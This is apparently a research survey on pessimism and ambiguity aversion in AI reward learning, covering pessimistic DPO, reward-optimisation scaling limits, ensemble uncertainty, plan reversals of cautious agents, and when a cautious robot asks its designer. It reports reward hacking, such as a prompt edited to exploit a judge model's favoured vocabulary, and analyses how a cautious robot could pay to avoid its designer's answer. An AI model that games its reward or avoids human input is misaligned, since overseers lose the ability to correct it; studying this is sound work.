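Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to penalise. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, which makes DPO pessimistic by splitting the comparisons into separate parts and training a policy on each. Apart from a correction for each prompt, PEPO then gives every response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of these policies assigns to it. A DPO policy's probabilities imply a reward for each response, so this amounts to optimising against the lowest implied reward.

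With a finite number of prompts and responses, PEPO provably comes close to any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if the data hardly cover the bad responses. Pessimistic rules in offline reinforcement learning have the same kind of guarantee. Splitting the data into more parts makes PEPO more reliably pessimistic but leaves less data for each policy. In the experiments, two or three parts were enough to keep performance stable, and on two of the models more parts made performance worse.

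The experiments used AlpacaEval 2, in which an automatic judge compared each trained policy's responses with those of the same policy before training. Ordinary DPO's win rate rose over the first few passes through the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's levelled off. PEPO's peak win rates were 76.1% for Llama and 87.2% for Mistral. The next best method, which limits how far the policy moves from a reference, reached 70.7% and 82.8%.

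Averaging the implied rewards is the obvious neutral alternative, and is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the policies' probabilities. For example, one policy might give three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Combination | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (lowest implied reward) | 20% | 60% | 20% |
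| Geometric mean (average implied reward) | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| Plain average of the probabilities | 35% | 30% | 35% |

Averaging the rewards already favours the response that both policies find acceptable, but Barla and colleagues don't include averaging in their main results. Those results show that the whole method works, without separating the benefit of taking the minimum from the benefit of having several policies.

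### How much pessimism the data justify

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how hard it is worth optimising with a given amount of data. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. After $M$ comparisons, a policy that may move a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point can improve the expected true reward by at most

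$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

This limit depends on the amount of data because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The agent has no information about the others, so their expected reward is the average, and it can only gain by choosing well among the compared responses. The best of $n$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average.

With $p = 1$, the data can support a gain of at most about $5.2\sigma$ from 300,000 comparisons and $4.7\sigma$ from 30,000. The useful KL budget is roughly $\log(pM)$, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Aouad and colleagues checked the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It fitted the results with an $R^2$ between 97% and 99%.

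This limit holds no matter how an agent uses the comparisons, so pessimism can't raise it. A neutral agent with a correct posterior would reach the same limit and have no reason to optimise further. An agent that trusts its proxy too much might keep optimising and lose some of its gains, and a penalty can prevent that.

KL divergence is only a rough guide to the danger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training, best-of-$N$ selection and prompt editing in a mathematical framework. A policy can move far from its starting point without harm if the proxy is accurate where it goes, and it can do badly close to its starting point if it can exploit an error there. A uniform penalty on distance will therefore be too strong in some places and too weak in others. Small edits to a prompt can also change behaviour a great deal. In one production system, an edited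 prompt raised the pass rate on an automatic check from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary that the judge model scored highly, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

Cautious training might even make reward hacking worse, but the evidence is weak. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three strengths of the penalty for leaving a reference policy, then optimised each version against an ensemble of three small reward models. Their measure of reward hacking rose with the strength of the penalty, from 31 to 43 to 146, but three results fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The same setting also controlled the KL penalty in the second stage, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of cautious training in the first. And by the paper's own measure, the proxy reward had risen less than the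 true reward for most of the second stage, whereas reward hacking should make it rise more. The experiment also tests a penalty on the policy, not a penalty for uncertainty about the reward.

### Annotator disagreement and model ignorance

A reward model's prediction of which of two responses people prefer can be uncertain because the model has too little data or because people disagree. More comparisons would reduce only the uncertainty that comes from too little data. Penalising a response for that uncertainty is ambiguity aversion, while penalising it because a known share of users will dislike it is closer to risk aversion, since the outcome depends on which user receives it.

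An ensemble can separate the two to some extent. Let $p_k$ be the probability that reward model $k$ gives to people preferring the first response, $\bar p$ the average over the $n$ models, and $H$ the entropy, which is highest at a probability of one half. The total uncertainty then splits into

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{people are divided}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac1n\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{the models disagree}}$$

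If every model gives 0.5, the total is 0.69 and all of it is in the first term. If half the models give 0.95 and the rest 0.05, the total is still 0.69, but the first term is only 0.20 and the remaining 0.49 comes from disagreement between models.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses the first term to discard comparisons with no clear winner. It sends a prompt to the annotator when the reward models disagree strongly about which response is best, and otherwise uses the ensemble's label. In tests with models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, this gave higher win rates than three other methods with the same number of labels. The method is neither ambiguity-averse nor risk-averse, because it collects information about responses whose reward is uncertain without penalising them.

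Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines disagreement within an ensemble and variation between annotators into a single discount on the reward. When noise was added to the annotations, the agent using this discount had almost no safety violations, while the other methods had steadily more as the noise increased. The experiment tests something like a single attitude to all uncertainty, so it doesn't show which of the two sources of uncertainty an agent needs to guard against.

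The split between the two sources is also imperfect. A probability of 0.5 can mean that everyone finds two responses about equally good, or that half of people strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. The entropy is the same, but in the second case only, either choice serves half of the users badly. If the reward models share an error, they will all be confident and wrong, so both terms will be small.

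### Corrected estimates or ambiguity aversion

Researchers could find out whether a penalty corrects an estimate or expresses an attitude by collecting gold scores for a separate set of responses. Suppose these show that a response with an ensemble average of $m$ and a standard deviation of $s$ has an expected gold score of

$$0.8\,m - 0.4\,s$$

A neutral agent should then rank responses by $m - 0.5s$. It subtracts half the standard deviation only because disagreement predicts overestimation, although this makes it look pessimistic. A weight above 0.5 would express ambiguity aversion.

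An informative experiment would therefore compare the plain average, the corrected estimate and a larger penalty. If earlier gains came from correction, the corrected estimate should do at least as well on average as any penalty. The larger penalty should do worse on average, so it would be justified only if it did better under the least favourable of several plausible gold models.

Hahami and colleagues suggest that a penalty weight tuned for performance may be compensating for badly calibrated reward models. They argue that the usual training method is partly at fault because it treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. A training loss that preserves the annotators' confidence would improve the estimates directly and might reduce the need for a penalty.

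No one seems to have published the full comparison for language-model rewards. *SAGE* (2026) applies shrinkage to a related problem, estimating the real gain from prompts chosen because they did well in live tests. The true effects had a mean of 1.02% and an estimated standard deviation of 1.88 points, and the typical measurement error was 3.05 points. By those figures, a measured gain of 5% should shrink to about 2.1%. Its purpose is to report realistic gains, not to test whether a penalty would have chosen better prompts.

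The maths test by Afrin and Shihab comes closer. One of their rules was a weighted average that gave less weight to reward models whose errors were large or strongly correlated with the other models' errors. They fitted the weights on separate problems. This rule has no penalty for uncertainty, yet it selected a correct answer on 13 of the 120 problems, the same number as the minimum and the uncertainty penalty.

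## Whether a cautious agent keeps to its own plans

An ambiguity-averse agent that acts over many steps may abandon a good plan halfway, even though it has learned nothing new about the reward. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. The problem doesn't arise when a language model picks one response to a prompt, because it decides only once.

### A coin toss that changes the robot's mind

Suppose Alice minds either moss (hypothesis A) or lava (hypothesis B), but not both, and the robot considers the two hypotheses equally likely. A fair coin, independent of Alice's wishes, decides which of two deliveries the robot must make. After heads, the bold choice is to cross lava, which returns 8 under A and 0 under B. After tails, the bold choice is to cross moss, which returns 0 under A and 8 under B. The safe choice in either case is a road that returns 3.

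The table gives the expected return under each hypothesis and three agents' certainty equivalents. It covers complete plans before the toss, then the two choices after heads. The choices after tails have the same certainty equivalents as those after heads.

| | Under A | Under B | Maxmin | Square-root $\varphi$ | Square-root utility of the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan: always bold | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
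| Plan: always safe | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Plan: bold only after heads | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.19 | 2.47 |
| After heads: bold | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| After heads: safe | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both ambiguity-averse agents plan to be bold, but both take the road after the coin lands. Before the toss, the two deliveries hedge each other, because one of them suits Alice under either hypothesis. After heads, the moss delivery can no longer happen, so the hedge is gone. The robot gets a return of 3, although its plan had an expected return of 4 whatever Alice wants.

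The agent with a concave utility for the total return never plans to be bold, so it has nothing to reverse. Its value for a plan splits into separate parts for heads and tails:

$$\mathbb{E}[u(G)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[u(G)\mid \text{heads}] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[u(G)\mid \text{tails}]$$

The best plan therefore combines the best choice after heads with the best choice after tails. In longer tasks, the agent has to keep track of the reward it has already collected, because $u$ applies to the total.

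This consistency comes from expected utility, and other ways of treating all spread alike can lack it, even when the reward is known. Suppose tails brings a return of 20, and heads brings a choice between the dry road, worth 4, and the wet slope, which has even odds of being worth 10 or, if the agent slips, 0. An agent that applies CVaR to the worst half of cases plans to take the slope, because the worst half is the cases with heads, and the slope averages 5 in them. After heads, the worst half of the remaining cases is the slips, so the agent values the slope at 0 and takes the road.

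An agent that doesn't foresee its change of mind can waste resources. If the equipment for rough ground costs 0.5, the maxmin robot buys it, because the bold plan is still worth 3.5. It then takes the road anyway and ends up with 2.5, when it could have had 3 for certain.

An agent that does foresee this will avoid information. The robot expects 3 if it sees the coin before choosing between "bold" and "safe", and 4 if it has to choose beforehand, so it would give up as much as 1 not to see the coin. A participant in an online discussion of maxmin expected utility made a similar argument about a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet costs 50 cents and pays 1.10 dollars if this coin lands heads, another costs and pays the same amounts for tails, and a separate fair coin decides which bet is on offer. Accepting before the fair coin is tossed gains 5 cents on average,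 whatever the first coin's bias. Once the agent sees how the fair coin landed, the worst case is an average loss of 6 cents, so it would rather not see the result.

### Rectangular sets

The reversal disappears if the agent is as pessimistic in advance as it will be later. In the coin example, let $p_H$ be the probability of hypothesis A after heads and $p_T$ its probability after tails. The plan to be always bold is worth

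$$\tfrac12\cdot 8\,p_H + \tfrac12\cdot 8\,(1-p_T)$$

Since the coin has nothing to do with Alice, the robot's set contains only beliefs with $p_H = p_T$, and the value is 4 for all of them. If the worst case is taken over the two probabilities separately, it is $p_H = 0$ and $p_T = 1$, and the value is 0. In that case the robot plans to take the road and does so.

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, call a set of beliefs rectangular if whatever the agent might believe about the next piece of news can be combined with whatever it might believe after each possible piece of news. They consider agents that use maxmin at every stage and judge each situation only by what can still happen, a property economists call consequentialism. They prove that, under a few further axioms, such an agent is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates every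 distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. Any set has a smallest rectangular set containing it, which an engineer can build by listing the agent's possible beliefs at each step and combining them in every way.

The robot gives up a plan that is better on average under both hypotheses to get this consistency. Its enlarged set includes the belief that Alice minds lava if the coin lands heads and moss if it lands tails, even though the robot knows the coin doesn't affect what she minds. The per-step minimum in inverse reward design has the same form, because it lets the true reward change from one step to the next.

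Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn and when. The robot's original set causes no trouble if the robot must choose before the toss. An engineer therefore needs to know the order in which information will arrive before deciding how far to enlarge the set.

Rectangular sets also make planning easier. When the transition probabilities are unknown, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that rectangular sets are the only ones for which dynamic programming works in general. Dynamic programming finds a plan by working backwards, calculating each state's value from only the next reward and the values of the states that may follow.

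If only the reward is unknown, this attraction largely disappears. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the expected return is then linear in the reward. A linear program like BROIL's can find the plan with the best worst case over a finite set of reward hypotheses, even if that set isn't rectangular. Grand-Clément requires rectangularity again when the transitions are also uncertain.

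But an agent may later want to drop a plan that was easy to compute. Grand-Clément distinguishes a policy that is optimal from a given start from one optimal from every start. Always being bold is optimal before the toss but not after it. If the robot solves the linear program again after the toss lands heads, it gets a different answer.

### The smooth model

Milder ambiguity aversion makes consistency harder to achieve. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) look for the smooth model's counterpart to rectangular sets. They assume that $\varphi$ is smooth and strictly concave, and that the agent learns which of two events has occurred but still faces some uncertainty after either one. Under these assumptions, the agent can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism in only three kinds of case.

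One is that all of its ambiguity is about which event will occur, and none remains afterwards. That doesn't fit the robot, which still has doubts about Alice after the toss.

The agent can also apply $\varphi$ separately after each event and then average:

$$\tfrac12\big[\tfrac12\varphi(8)+\tfrac12\varphi(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\tfrac12\varphi(0)+\tfrac12\varphi(8)\big]$$

With a square-root $\varphi$, the bold plan is now worth 2 in advance, the same as being bold after the toss, so the robot plans to take the road. This formula keeps the robot consistent, but it also makes the robot averse to some kinds of chance, including the toss itself. Suppose a route returns 8 after heads and 0 after tails under both hypotheses. An agent averse only to ambiguity values it at 4, but this robot values it at 2.

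The remaining possibility is an exponential $\varphi$ together with a condition on beliefs. When the odds of the two events are known, the condition is that the agent's doubts about what follows one event are independent of its doubts about what follows the other. The robot's doubts are not independent, because the same Alice judges both deliveries.

Even with independent doubts, the engineer would have to adjust the degree of aversion. At $\alpha = 1$, the bold plan would be worth 1.35 in advance, so the robot would prefer it to a road worth 1. If the robot recalculated after heads with the same $\alpha$, it would value crossing the lava at only 0.69 and take the road instead. Halving $\alpha$ after the toss prevents this reversal, because each delivery had a weight of one half in the original plan.

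### What dynamic programming permits

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* examines whether other measures of caution, such as CVaR, work with dynamic programming, and proves that very few do. In its setting, the agent knows the reward but not the transition probabilities. The agent computes the expected return under each transition model, then applies a measure $\rho$ to the distribution of these expected returns. The theorem assumes that $\rho$ depends only on this distribution, never ranks an option below one that it always matches or beats, and does not give everything the same value. A measure counts as working only if dynamic programming gives the right values in every problem where the agent's beliefs about different states are independent and leave no gaps between possible models.

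If nature draws the transition probabilities once and keeps them fixed, only the worst-case and best-case measures meet the paper's conditions. If nature draws new ones at every step, the average does too. Replacing the ranking condition with a form of continuity rules out the worst and best cases, and the average then meets the conditions only if nature draws new probabilities at every step.

Part of the proof shows that the measure must satisfy two simple equations. For independent $X$ and $Y$ and any $c \ge 0$,

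$$\rho(X+Y)=\rho(X)+\rho(Y), \qquad \rho(cX)=c\,\rho(X)$$

CVaR violates the equation for sums. If two independent amounts are each 10 or 0 with even odds, each has a CVaR of 0 over the worst half of cases, but their sum has a CVaR of 5. The exponential formula violates the equation for scaling. With $\theta = 5$, an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 2.83, and an even chance of 20 or 0 is worth 3.37, which is less than twice as much. The rest of the proof represents $\rho$ as a mixture of exponential formulas with different degrees of caution, and shows that only the extremes and the neutral case can satisfy all the requirements.

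When transition probabilities are fixed but unknown, an agent can't simply replace them with their average. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step and keeps running with a fixed but unknown probability, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before. The machine is worth 1.39 on average, but an agent that plans with the average probability of one half calculates 1.33, because it ignores that a machine still running after many steps is probably reliable.

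This problem doesn't arise when the transitions are known and the agent gets no news about the unknown reward. Planning with the average reward $\bar R$ then gives exactly the right expected return, even though the true reward never changes. A neutral agent can therefore use dynamic programming here, even if the theorem seems to rule this out.

The theorem's result about the worst case, by contrast, does not carry over to uncertainty about rewards. The theorem assumes that beliefs about different states are independent, but a reward hypothesis usually links them. If Alice minds one lava cell, for example, she minds them all. In the coin example, the link between lava and moss makes agents with either extreme attitude depart from their own plans.

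| Attitude | Value of the whole bold plan | Average of its values after heads and after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 4 |
| Best case | 4 | 8 |

Dynamic programming uses the last column, so it is right only for the neutral agent. If the robot's doubts about the reward in different states were independent, it would also be right for an agent that uses the worst case, or a fixed compromise such as valuing each state halfway between its average reward and its lowest possible one. The theorem rules out such compromises when the transitions are unknown, but with known transitions the return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its compromise value is the same weighted sum of the states' compromise values.

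The paper mentions ways around its theorem. An engineer can improve a policy by gradient methods instead of working backwards, or apply a risk measure anew at every step, though the resulting criterion is harder to interpret. An engineer can also add information to the state. For an agent with a concave utility, adding the return so far is enough. That wouldn't help the robot in the coin example, because nothing has happened yet except the toss. The robot would instead need to remember what it had planned to do after tails.

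### Keeping the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) accept this in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* and let the agent's beliefs depend on its plan. After each piece of news, the agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions in its set, chosen so that the planned action remains optimal. In the coin example, crossing lava after heads has an expected return of $8p_H$, which is at least 3 if $p_H \ge \tfrac38$. The robot can therefore keep to its plan after heads by discarding every belief that gives hypothesis A a probability below 37.5%.

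These beliefs depend on more than evidence. If the lava delivery had been the robot's only possible task, it would have planned to take the road and would have had no reason to discard anything. So the robot makes opposite choices in the same situation, depending on what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Hanany and Klibanoff show that this dependence is sometimes unavoidable. In one of their examples, an agent learns that a ball from an urn is either black or red. To keep to its plan, it must put the chance of black between 53% and 57% in one betting problem and between 44% and 47% in another, although the urn and the news are the same.

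This dependence makes sense for the owner of a thousand robots. If every robot tosses its own coin, about half will deliver across lava and half across moss. If all of them are bold, the fleet's average return is close to 4 under either hypothesis. A robot that has seen heads can't cross moss itself, but hundreds of others are doing so, so the fleet is still hedged. This reasoning doesn't apply to a single robot making a single delivery, because the delivery that would have balanced its own never takes place.

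Commitment doesn't require special beliefs. The engineer computes a policy once, and the robot follows it without reconsidering. This is easy to build, but the policy has to cover everything that might happen. If the robot meets something unforeseen and plans again, or if someone restarts its planner after the toss, it will take the road.

The robot can also recalculate and still keep to its plan. Grand-Clément shows that if the set of possible rewards includes all weighted averages of its members, the best worst-case value is the same whether the agent or the adversary moves first. The plan with the best worst case is therefore also a best plan for some average reward in the set. In the coin example, even odds on A and B work, because being bold is then worth 4 after either toss and taking the road is worth only 3. The robot can use its ambiguity aversion once, to choose a plan and the odds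 that support it, and then behave like a neutral agent with those odds. If several plans tie, it also has to remember which one it chose. The odds still depend on the whole problem. For the lava delivery alone, they would have to give A a probability of at most 37.5% for taking the road to be optimal.

### The dispute over rationality

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that these difficulties discredit ambiguity aversion as a standard of rational choice. They ask whether people who make Ellsberg's choices would stand by them after seeing the consequences of those choices.

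One of their examples concerns money already spent. An urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown mix. A maxmin agent can pay 3 to receive 10 if the ball is yellow. It then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on black or red for a prize of 10. If the agent pays, its best plan is to bet on red, because red and yellow together have a known chance of two in three, and this plan is worth 3.67 after the 3 is subtracted. If it doesn't pay, its best plan is to bet on black, which is worth 3.33. So it pays 3 and plans to bet on red, but at any price above 3.33 it would keep its money and bet on black.

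Suppose the agent keeps to its plan and the ball isn't yellow. It now bets on red because it paid earlier, and would have bet on black if it hadn't. The payment can't be recovered and the yellow prize can no longer be won, so neither should affect the bet. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think anyone who understood this would be embarrassed.

They also object to letting the agent drop its plan. An agent that fails to foresee its reversal can end up worse off in every possible case than if it had chosen differently, as the robot did when it bought equipment it never used. An agent that does foresee the reversal may refuse free information, and they compare it to a statistician who chooses to ignore some of the data. They suspect that people who avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn are misapplying a habit that serves them well when an opponent might manipulate the odds. Alice isn't an opponent, and shrinkage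 already corrects for the proxy errors that a planner's own search turns up.

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that a theory can have any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and full freedom in modelling attitudes to ambiguity, but not all three. He agrees that ending up with less in every case is irrational, and shares some of the unease about beliefs that depend on plans. But he thinks Al-Najjar and Weinstein's remaining complaints reflect their own preferences.

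His main argument is that refusing to look at the coin doesn't show that the robot dislikes information, because looking also takes away its commitment to the bold plan. If the robot could look and still bind itself, looking could do no harm, because the robot could always bind itself to ignore what it saw. Similarly, preferring an even chance of 10 or 0 to a sure 2 doesn't show that someone likes risk.

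Siniscalchi also gives an example in which information would help a maxmin agent if it could commit to a plan. Without the information, the agent can bet on red alone or on black and yellow together, and its best option is worth 3.33. If it first learns whether the ball is yellow, it can plan to win on both red and yellow, which is worth 6.67. But it will switch to black if it learns that the ball isn't yellow, so its prospects are still worth only 3.33 and the information has no value to it.

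Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, questions whether the reversals are inconsistent. An agent plans for the news it expects, which may differ from the news the theorist assumes. In Hill's example, an investor bets on a drug trial, and the theorist assumes she will learn only whether the results are bad. If she thinks the company might also announce nothing, she may prefer one bet after learning that the results aren't bad and the other after hearing nothing. Whichever bet she prefers in advance, she would then choose it in some situation she has planned for. If dynamic consistency is defined by the situations an agent plans for, it is compatible with ambiguity aversion and consequentialism. Hill also argues that agents turn down information only when it would compromise other information they expected to get.

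That doesn't help the robot, which knows that it will see either heads or tails and nothing else. For such cases, Hill proves that a consistent agent must have a rectangular set. He treats this as a requirement that the agent's present beliefs cohere with those it expects to have later. To meet it, the robot would have to admit beliefs in which a coin toss reveals what Alice wants, and it would again value the bold plan at 0.

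Siniscalchi's appeal to taste is also weaker for an artificial agent than for a person, because Alice bears the consequences of the robot's choices. If she doesn't mind risk, a robot that is always bold serves her better whichever terrain she dislikes, and the reversal lowers her return by 1 on average. If she is averse to risk, with a square-root utility for the return, she wants the robot to take the road after either toss, and a robot with that utility would have planned to do so from the start.

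## Whether a cautious agent asks its designer

The robot that drops its bold plan after a coin toss does so because it still doesn't know what Alice objects to, and she could tell it. How much a robot would give up to hear her answer depends on the form of its caution and on the routes available, and some cautious robots would even give something up to avoid hearing it.

### Why free information can't hurt a neutral agent

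In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that someone who maximises expected utility should never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Evidence is free in this sense if getting it changes neither the available actions nor the value of their outcomes. Being told how a novel ends, for example, isn't free evidence if it makes reading the novel less enjoyable. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad*, note precursors to Good's proof in the work of Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage.

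Let $e$ stand for the possible answers and $a^*$ for the best action without an answer. Then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid e] \;\ge\; \sum_e P(e)\,\mathbb{E}[u(a^*)\mid e] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[u(a^*)]$$

The left side is the value of choosing after hearing the answer. The inequality holds because, after any answer, the best action is at least as good as $a^*$. The equality holds because an average of conditional averages is the overall average. If some answer would make another action strictly better than $a^*$, the agent gains from hearing it.

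An ambiguity-averse agent also picks whatever it ranks highest after each answer, so the inequality isn't the problem. The equality fails. If the probabilities of the answers are known, a maxmin agent has

$$\min_P \mathbb{E}_P[u(a^*)] \;\ge\; \sum_e P(e)\,\min_P \mathbb{E}_P[u(a^*)\mid e]$$

because on the right the worst case can differ from one answer to the next. An action can therefore lose value on average just because the agent will evaluate it after the answer instead of before. The bold plan lost value in this way, from 4 before the toss to 0 after either result. A concave $\varphi$ has the same effect in a milder form.

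### The price of a perfect answer

Suppose Alice's answer would reveal for certain which reward hypothesis is true. The robot could then take the best route under that hypothesis. No single route does better than that under any hypothesis, so even a maxmin robot would accept the answer if it didn't have to give up any reward to get it. The robots differ in how much reward they would give up for the answer.

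The dry road returns 4 under both hypotheses, while the lava field returns 10 under A and 0 under B. The two hypotheses are equally likely. If asking the designer which one is true reduces the return by $c$, a robot that asks will cross the lava under A and get $10-c$, or take the road under B and get $4-c$.

- The neutral robot expects $7-c$ with the answer and 5 without it, so it will pay up to 2.
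- The robot with a square-root $\varphi$ takes the road if it doesn't ask, so its highest price solves $\tfrac12\sqrt{10-c}+\tfrac12\sqrt{4-c}=\sqrt4$. The two roots add up to 4 and their squares differ by 6, so the roots differ by $\tfrac32$. The smaller root is $\tfrac54$, and $c = 4-\tfrac{25}{16} = \tfrac{39}{16}$, or about 2.44.
- The maxmin robot has a worst case of $4-c$ with the answer and 4 without it, so it will pay nothing. Under its worst hypothesis, the answer only confirms that it should take the road.

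These amounts change when other routes are available. The table adds either the wet slope, which has an expected return of 5 under both hypotheses, or a moss field, which returns 0 under A and 10 under B. The robot has to pick one route outright except in the last row.

| Available routes | Neutral | Square-root $\varphi$ | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, lava | 2 | 2.44 | 0 |
| Road, lava, wet slope | 2.5 | 2.19 | 0 |
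| Road, lava, moss | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Road, lava, moss, or a coin toss between routes | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Adding the moss field takes the maxmin robot from paying nothing to paying more than the neutral one. There is now a route worth 10 under every hypothesis, but without asking the robot can't tell which route that is and settles for 4. In general, if the robot can't toss a coin, its price is

$$\min_R \max_a g_a(R) \;-\; \max_a \min_R g_a(R)$$

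where $g_a(R)$ is the expected return of action $a$ under hypothesis $R$. A coin toss between lava and moss guarantees an expected 5 without any answer, which brings the price down to the neutral one.

More caution doesn't always make the robot willing to give up more reward for an answer, either. If its only options are the road and the lava field, and $\varphi$ is exponential, the most it would give up rises from 2 for a neutral robot to about 2.6 at $\alpha = 0.08$, then falls to 0.7 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.07 at $\alpha = 10$. Mild caution makes the lava field less attractive, so the robot would give up more to find out whether it can safely cross. Once the robot is cautious enough to take the road without asking, further caution only lowers the value it places on the chance of learning that the lava field is safe.

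A maxmin robot behaves more sensibly if it keeps a range of posteriors. If the probability of B lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the robot's expected reward after hearing the answer is at least $10 - 6\times0.6 = 6.4$, and it will give up as much as 2.4 in reward to ask. That amount falls to zero only if the range includes certainty that Alice minds lava. An engineer who wants a robot that asks questions therefore has good reason to keep the probabilities instead of planning with a list of hypotheses without them.

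### Answers that may mislead

Alice may misread the question, or the robot may mishear her. Suppose the robot has solid grounds for its even odds, so without a reply it crosses the lava for an expected 5. It knows only that her reply is correct with some probability $k$ between 0.5 and 0.9, whichever hypothesis is true.

If she says the lava is fine, the chance that she really doesn't mind is between 0.5 and 0.9, and the robot crosses. If she says she minds, that chance is between 0.1 and 0.5. Crossing could then be worth as little as 1, so a maxmin robot takes the road. Its expected return from acting on her reply is

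$$\tfrac12\cdot 10k + \tfrac12\cdot 4 = 5k + 2$$

which is 4.5 in the worst case. The robot would pay up to 0.5 to avoid a reply that is never more likely to be wrong than right. A neutral robot that puts $k$ at 0.7 expects 5.5 and would pay up to 0.5 to hear it.

Philosophers and statisticians call this dilation, because any answer widens a single probability into a range. Bradley and Steele give a starker case. Two urns hold ten marbles each, with ten black and ten white marbles divided between them in an unknown way. A fair coin picks an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. Before you know which urn the coin picked, the chance of black is exactly one half, so a bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white is worth 1. Once you know the urn, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1. A maxmin agent would then turn down the bet, so beforehand it would pay almost 1 to avoid learning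 which urn it was.

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld had discussed similar cases in 2008. One response is to accept such cases, as Grünwald and Halpern do in *When Ignorance is Bliss*. They argue that people who represent their uncertainty by a set of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant. Bradley and Steele find it hard to see how anyone could sensibly pay to avoid information, since a person can disregard unhelpful evidence for free. But the maxmin robot expects to act on what it hears, just as it expects to act on the coin toss it prefers not to see.

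Bradley and Steele compare a set of probabilities to a committee. Each member has definite beliefs, so by Good's theorem each would welcome the evidence if they alone made the decision afterwards. But the committee makes the decision jointly, and a member who knows that it will settle disagreements by maxmin may vote against getting the evidence.

They would keep the sets of probabilities and give up maxmin. Their preferred rule excludes an option only if some other option has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. After Alice says she minds lava, neither the road nor the lava field is better under every distribution, so both remain permissible. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes allows the agent to do so. For a robot the rule is incomplete, because the engineer still has to decide what the robot does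 when several options are permissible. The engineer could have the robot ask whenever asking is permissible.

Aversion to known risks can lead to the same avoidance if it takes a form other than expected utility. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points to Buchak's risk-weighted theory, in which an agent gives extra weight to the possibility that evidence will mislead it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Alice doesn't mind lava, her replies are right 75% of the time, and the robot uses $r(p)=p^2$. Without a reply, the lava field is worth $0.8^2\cdot10 = 6.4$, and the robot crosses. If she says she minds, the chance that she doesn't is still 57%, but the lava field is now worth only 3.3, so the robot takes the road. Before hearing the reply, it therefore faces a 60% chance of 10, a 35% chance of 4 and a 5% chance of 0, which is worth

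$$0.95^2\cdot 4 + 0.6^2\cdot 6 = 5.77$$

The ambiguity-averse robot would give up as much as 0.63 to avoid asking. A robot that maximises expected utility would never do this, however concave its utility function.

People seem to avoid information in some of these situations but not others. *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko) found that information had negative value when it made hedging impossible, as the coin toss does for the robot, and that the value people placed on information was correlated with their ambiguity aversion. *Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2019) tested a case much like Alice's unreliable reply. Subjects bet on an urn with known odds, then received a message whose truth depended on a draw from an urn with an unknown mix. The standard models predict that ambiguity-averse people will value their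 bets less after such a message, but these subjects valued them the same. The robot's reluctance to hear an unreliable reply may therefore reflect the models more than the human attitude they describe.

### Choosing the question

A robot that is willing to ask must also decide what to ask. Alice's proxy reward is evidence only that the behaviour it produces in training is close to the best, so it reveals little about which of two mediocre options she would prefer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* elicits these preferences by repeatedly asking the designer to choose from a small set of candidate rewards that the agent has selected.

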